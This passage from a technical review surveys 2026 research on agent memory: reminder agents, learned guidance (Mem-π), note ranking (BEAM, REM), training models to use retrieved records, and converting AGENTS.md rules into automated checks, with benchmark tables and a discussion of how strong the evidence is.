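| A reminder at every step | 72.0% | 58.8% | 59.6% | 61.5% | 63.5% |
| Reminders without a bank | 62.0% | 54.4% | 66.7% | 60.8% | 61.0% |
| Notes retrieved by Mem0 | 68.0% | 59.6% | 58.8% | 60.8% | 62.1% |

The full system scores 61.2% here and 61.8% in the main results because its retail scores differ by two tasks.

Showing the whole bank helped less than showing a selection from it. This fits the idea that an agent can overlook a note it has been shown, but the difference is only seven tasks out of 278.

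The evidence for withholding some reminders is weaker, because an agent that got a reminder at every step completed one more task in total than the full system. Wu and colleagues emphasize the mean of the three domains, where the full system leads by 0.8 points. But each of the 50 airline tasks counts more than twice as much in that mean as a retail or telecom task, and the lead comes from three airline tasks.

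Sonnet 4.5 completed only one fewer task overall when the bank was removed from the full system. In that version, Opus 4.6 had no stored notes and commented on what it could see. The airline results were worse than with no help at all, perhaps because those tasks depend more on facts from much earlier, but the telecom result was the best of any version. Mem0 also finished one task behind the full system. The trial shows that Sonnet 4.5 benefits from help, but it gives little evidence about which kind it needs, because four quite different kinds ended within two tasks of each other.

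### Reminder or advice

In the main result, a stronger model gave reminders to a weaker one. On Terminal-Bench, Sonnet 4.5 with reminders from Opus 4.6 completed two more tasks than Opus 4.6 did alone. Some of that gain may have come from Opus 4.6's judgment about the task.

When Opus 4.6 filled both roles, the gain shrank to about 2.5 points on each benchmark. This is a fairer test of reminding, although the second copy still adds extra thinking. The agent completed only two more tasks on one benchmark and seven more on the other, so chance could explain the gains.

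Even the 8.3-point gain is a net gain of only seven tasks, and how convincing it is depends on how many tasks succeeded only with the reminders and how many succeeded only without them. If those numbers were seven and zero, a split that lopsided would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. If they were 15 and 8, a gap at least that large would happen by chance about one time in five.

The trial also can't fully separate helping the agent notice a note from fetching the note for it, because a reminder after compaction may restore text that had left the context window. And the agent makes and uses its notes within one task, so the trial doesn't test how well notes carry over between sessions.

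The system's main overhead is running the memory agent at every step, even when it says nothing. To reduce this, Wu and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, to remind the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Before training, the smaller model's reminders slightly lowered the acting agent's average score on a set of practice tasks, from 0.709 to 0.693. Training on examples from a prompted memory agent raised the score to 0.720, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, raised it to 0.734. On Terminal-Bench, success rose from 37.6% to 41.1%, a difference of three tasks. Greater general ability is a less likely explanation here because the helper was the smaller model, but three tasks is very little evidence.

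### Writing guidance for the current task

The memory agent mainly targets noticing and following. Other systems try to improve what reaches the agent in the first place. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mem-π*, replaced the search with a small model that reads the task and the agent's first observation, then writes guidance for that task or abstains. The model stores past experience in its weights. It first learns to reproduce hints drawn from earlier runs, then practises with an agent. For each practice task, the agent makes one attempt without guidance and several with different guidance:

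Δ = V_abstain − V_generate

V_abstain is the result without guidance, and V_generate is the average result with it. Training teaches the model to stay silent when Δ is positive and to give guidance when Δ is negative. Suppose an agent succeeds without guidance, scoring 1, but succeeds in only three of seven guided attempts. Ignoring a small penalty for long guidance, Δ is 1 − 3/7 ≈ 0.57, so the model learns to stay silent on tasks like this one.

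GPT-5.4-mini completed 27.1% of WebArena tasks without memory, 31.4% with ordinary search and 43.1% with Mem-π. Mem-π raised its average over four benchmarks from 45.3% to 55.4%. On WebArena, Mem-π abstained on about 71% of the easiest tasks and 13% of the hardest.

Two cases suggest why search did worse. For a task about the top three entries in a table, search returned a hint from a similar task to read the first two rows, while Mem-π wrote a hint to take the first three. In another task, a customer wanted the best way to store 40 cards, but the retrieved hint was to search for a "game card case". Mem-π gave no hint, and the agent searched more broadly and succeeded.

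The benefit of withholding guidance is hard to isolate. A version with only the first stage of training always gave guidance and scored 35.0% on WebArena, but the second stage improved both the guidance and the choice of when to give it. Wang and colleagues also tested a version that kept the second stage but did not guarantee an unguided attempt for comparison, and it scored 38.3%.

Mem-π fixes the fetching step and the part of the writing step that fits a lesson to a task, but the agent still has to notice and follow the guidance. Training requires many repeated attempts, and because the experience is stored in the model's weights, a developer can't open a file and delete a wrong lesson. Keeping the written notes and learning when to search them takes fewer resources. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) reports that this raised GPT-4.1-mini's average success by 2.6 to 4.2 points over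 G-Memory, while using 10.9% to 24.1% fewer input tokens.

### Ranking notes by how much they help

A search usually ranks notes by similarity to the task, which doesn't show whether a note will help. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as Belief*, tested BEAM, a system that estimates each note's usefulness v for the current task:

v ~ Beta(α, β), with expected value α / (α + β)

The Beta distribution describes an uncertain probability using two parameters, α and β. With simple counting, both would start at 1, and each success would add 1 to α and each failure 1 to β. One success in one trial would then give an expected value of 0.67, while 97 successes in 100 trials would give 0.96 with much less uncertainty. BEAM uses a small trained model, rather than simple counts, to predict α and β from the task and the note together, so the same note can rank high for one task and low for another.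 BEAM then draws a random value from each note's distribution and picks the notes with the highest values, so it sometimes picks little-tested notes.

To learn which notes help, BEAM repeats the task with each supplied note removed in turn:

A_i = R(all notes) − R(all notes except i)

R is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so A_i is 1 if the agent succeeds with note i and fails without it. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) similarly defines a note's usefulness as the change in reward from adding it to an otherwise unchanged context. The method can undervalue duplicates. If two notes contain the same warning against `make clean-all`, removing either one doesn't change the outcome, so both score zero. *UpliftMem* (2026) instead assigns values to whole sets of notes.

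Across five benchmarks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 48.2% without memory, 49.5% with the best existing system and 53.4% with BEAM. The corresponding averages for Gemini 2.5 Flash were 48.6%, 52.1% and 54.6%. Several existing systems did worse than no memory on some benchmarks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's scores also fell on three benchmarks when Xu and colleagues chose notes by similarity alone, evidence that poor note selection was part of the problem.

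Besides ranking notes, BEAM writes a summary of the selected ones for each task, and removing the summary also lowered scores. The benchmarks consist of exam questions and short programs, so they don't show whether better ranking helps during long agent runs. Learning the rankings requires an extra attempt for every supplied note and a reliable way to mark each attempt right or wrong.

In one coding trial, even perfect retrieval didn't help. For each of 99 bugs, Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (*REM*, 2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the past run that the benchmark had labeled as related. The agent fixed 23 bugs with a summary of that run and 24 with the raw record, compared with 23 without notes in the same round. It mentioned only 27% of the file and function names in the raw record and 46% of those in the summary.

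REM stores each run as a document of about 270 tokens, organised by how the agent found, understood, fixed and checked the problem. Agents mentioned 69% of the names in these documents, although this doesn't prove that they used the information. After the agent fails a test, REM also shows it the detailed edits from the earlier run once, then removes them. Over three rounds, Sonnet 4.5 fixed 27.6% of the bugs with REM and 24.9% without notes, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.22). The document alone gave 26.9%, which is little evidence that the timing of the edits mattered. Cost fell by 17%, a clearer benefit than the change in bugs fixed.

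### Training models to use memory

If an agent has a useful record and fails to use it, one possible fix is to train the agent rather than change its memory. Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, trained small models on easier kinds of ALFWorld task and tested them on harder kinds they had not been trained on. During training, some models had two retrieved records of past attempts in the context window, and others had none. The table shows success on the harder tasks.

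| Model | No records in training or test | Records in test only | Records in training and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3-8B | 34.4% | 67.2% | 88.5% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 1.6% | 3.3% | 73.8% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 21.3% | 70.5% | 90.2% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B-1M | 23.0% | 68.9% | 91.8% |

In the last two columns, the models received records from the same collection through the same search during the test, so the difference between the columns comes from training. This is strong evidence that these models had trouble using the records they received, and that training can repair the last two steps, noticing and following. Gemma 3-4B is the clearest case, since the records barely helped it until it had trained with them.

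The records came mostly from a scripted expert and covered the same kinds of tasks as the test, which makes them easier to use than a short lesson from a failure. Gains were smaller on ScienceWorld, where Ministral 3-8B rose from 28.1% to 42.2% and Gemma 3-4B didn't improve. Ferraz and colleagues also let Ministral 3-8B learn from its own earlier attempts, nearly all of which had failed. This helped on ALFWorld but hurt on ScienceWorld. *MemHarness* (2026) trains a model to compare a memory's original situation with the current one and to ignore the memory if it doesn't help.

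Training can also improve the notes themselves. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II*, used long tasks in which the harness clears the context window when it is nearly full. To continue, the agent must have saved what it needs in files. A larger teacher model, Qwen3.8-27B, scores every token that the smaller student writes:

A = log q − log p

Here q is the probability the teacher gives the token, and p is the probability the student gives it. Training makes a token more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

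Average success across five kinds of task rose from 45.3% to 64.6% for Qwen3.5-4B and from 54.2% to 66.5% for the 9-billion-parameter version. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which was not used in training, Qwen3.5-4B improved from 23.1% to 30.0%.

Two further tests show that most of the improvement came from writing better notes. When the researchers emptied an agent's notes at the first clearing, or replaced them with notes from another run, it succeeded less often. When they trained Qwen3.5-4B again without the teacher's scores for the text of its notes, most of the gain disappeared, while leaving out the scores for the same number of random tokens had little effect (63.3%).

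Both kinds of training require access to a model's weights, so developers who use closed models usually can't do either. It is also unclear how much the largest models would gain, since Qwen3.8-27B already scored 76.0% on Luo and colleagues' tasks without special training in memory.

### Turning written rules into checks

A script can check a rule even when the agent has forgotten it. Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, built a system that turns an AGENTS.md file into such checks. A language model first rewrites each instruction so that it makes sense alone, using the headings above it. "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing", for example, becomes a rule about backend tests only. The system then produces one of several kinds of check:

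- a script that intercepts a forbidden command before it runs;
- a search for forbidden patterns in the code;
- a test of which parts of the program depend on which others;
- for rules that need judgment, a review by a language model, which gives a warning and doesn't block anything.

To enforce the lesson about `make clean-all`, the system would place its own script called `make` where the computer looks first for commands. The script would refuse `clean-all`, show the agent the rule, and pass any other request to the real program. The agent would no longer have to notice that the rule applies or follow it unaided, and the note would no longer have to reach the context window, but somebody must still have written the right rule.

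Sharma tested GPT-5.2 on 300 problems from real Python projects. One group had only AGENTS.md in its context window. The others also got up to five rounds of feedback from either Claude Opus 4.5 or the checks.

| Measure | AGENTS.md only | Feedback from a model | Feedback from checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final code with no detected violation | 67.0% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Problems solved | 53.0% | 52.3% | 57.3% |
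| Average time per problem | 328 seconds | 461 seconds | 422 seconds |

The compliance figures are biased toward the checks because the same kind of check gave the feedback and graded the result. When Opus 4.5 reviewed the final code, it found no fault in 30.1% of cases with checks and 29.2% with AGENTS.md alone. It may have objected to things the rules didn't cover, but its reviews don't independently support the 21-point gain in compliance. The rise in problems solved is better evidence because the projects' own tests measured it, and it shows at least that the checks didn't prevent the agent from doing its job.

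Checks also make mistakes. People examined 384 of the violations the checks found in existing code and judged about 83% of them genuine. Sharma deliberately interprets ambiguous rules strictly, so "Use pnpm" also blocks three similar tools throughout the project, even if the developer meant only one folder. The test files were unusual because a model had written them from the projects' existing documentation.

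Old checks also need maintenance, because a script will keep blocking a command even when the rule behind it is outdated, whereas an agent can question an outdated written rule. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), a developer describes a personal system in which every mistake likely to recur had to become a written rule or a check. The system had no automatic way to retire old lessons, and the developer pruned the rules only once, by hand.

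### Rules in view, with and without checks

In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much checking helps once an agent has the right rule. They collected one developer's corrections to coding agents over about two months and built 19 tasks with 29 preferences to follow, such as cleaning up temporary files. The table gives the average for six models.

| What the agent received | Preferences followed |
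|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Past corrections retrieved by Mem0 | 42.5% |
| Only the relevant rules | 54.0% |
| All the rules | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules, with checks | 70.1% |

Removing irrelevant rules didn't help, so clutter probably wasn't the main obstacle in this small test. Agents sometimes repeated a rule in their plan and then failed to follow it. Zhou and colleagues call the difference between having a rule and following it the access–compliance gap. The version with checks also stated more precisely when each rule applied, which may explain part of the 16-point gain.

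The full TellOnce system learns rules from a user's corrections and tries to write a check for each rule. Before using a check, it generates examples that follow the rule, break it or fall outside it. The check must classify all of them correctly, and a separate model call must confirm the labels. If no check passes, a clear rule stays as ordinary text.

In a larger trial with simulated users, Zhou and colleagues measured how often an agent's work violated a learned preference. Both columns use the same selected rules.

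| Benchmark | Model | Violations, rules as text | Violations, rules with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena | GPT-5.6 Luna | 49.8% | 34.7% |
| ClawArena | GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.5% | 39.2% |
| ClawArena | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.7% | 68.8% |
| MemoryArena | GPT-5.6 Luna | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| MemoryArena | GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.1% | 12.6% |
| MemoryArena | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.2% | 14.5% |

Checks made a large difference on ClawArena but added little in MemoryArena's travel-planning tasks, where text already worked well. Task scores barely changed. The checks used extra computation, and many violations remained, partly because the system can't test every preference and limits the number of revision requests.

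### Whether stronger models still need help

Several of these remedies helped weaker models more than stronger ones, and in one trial the strongest models seemed to do worse with notes. Chen and colleagues gave REM's short document to five models and ran the 99 coding tasks once per condition.

| Model | Solved without notes | Solved with the document |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 24.2% |
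| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23.2% | 27.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.3% | 32.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47.5% | 39.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 52.5% | 50.5% |

Opus 4.8 solved eight fewer problems with the document. It also did worse (42.4%) with a document from the past run labeled as related, so bad retrieval doesn't seem to be the reason. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model would have found the fault by itself, but the note displaced its reasoning. But Sonnet 4.5's result without notes varied by three problems between rounds, so most of the differences in the table are too small to rely on.

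A capable model could often diagnose these bugs from the code, but greater ability doesn't reveal a user's preferences. Without memory, GPT-5.6 Sol violated a preference in every round of every ClawArena test, and Haiku 4.5 did so in 98.8% of rounds. Even when both models could see the relevant rules, Sol did no better than Luna, although Sol scored far higher on MemoryArena's tasks.

A strong model could work out part of the warning about `make clean-all` by reading the build script, which shows which folder the command deletes. But it might not learn from the script that the build can't recreate what was inside.
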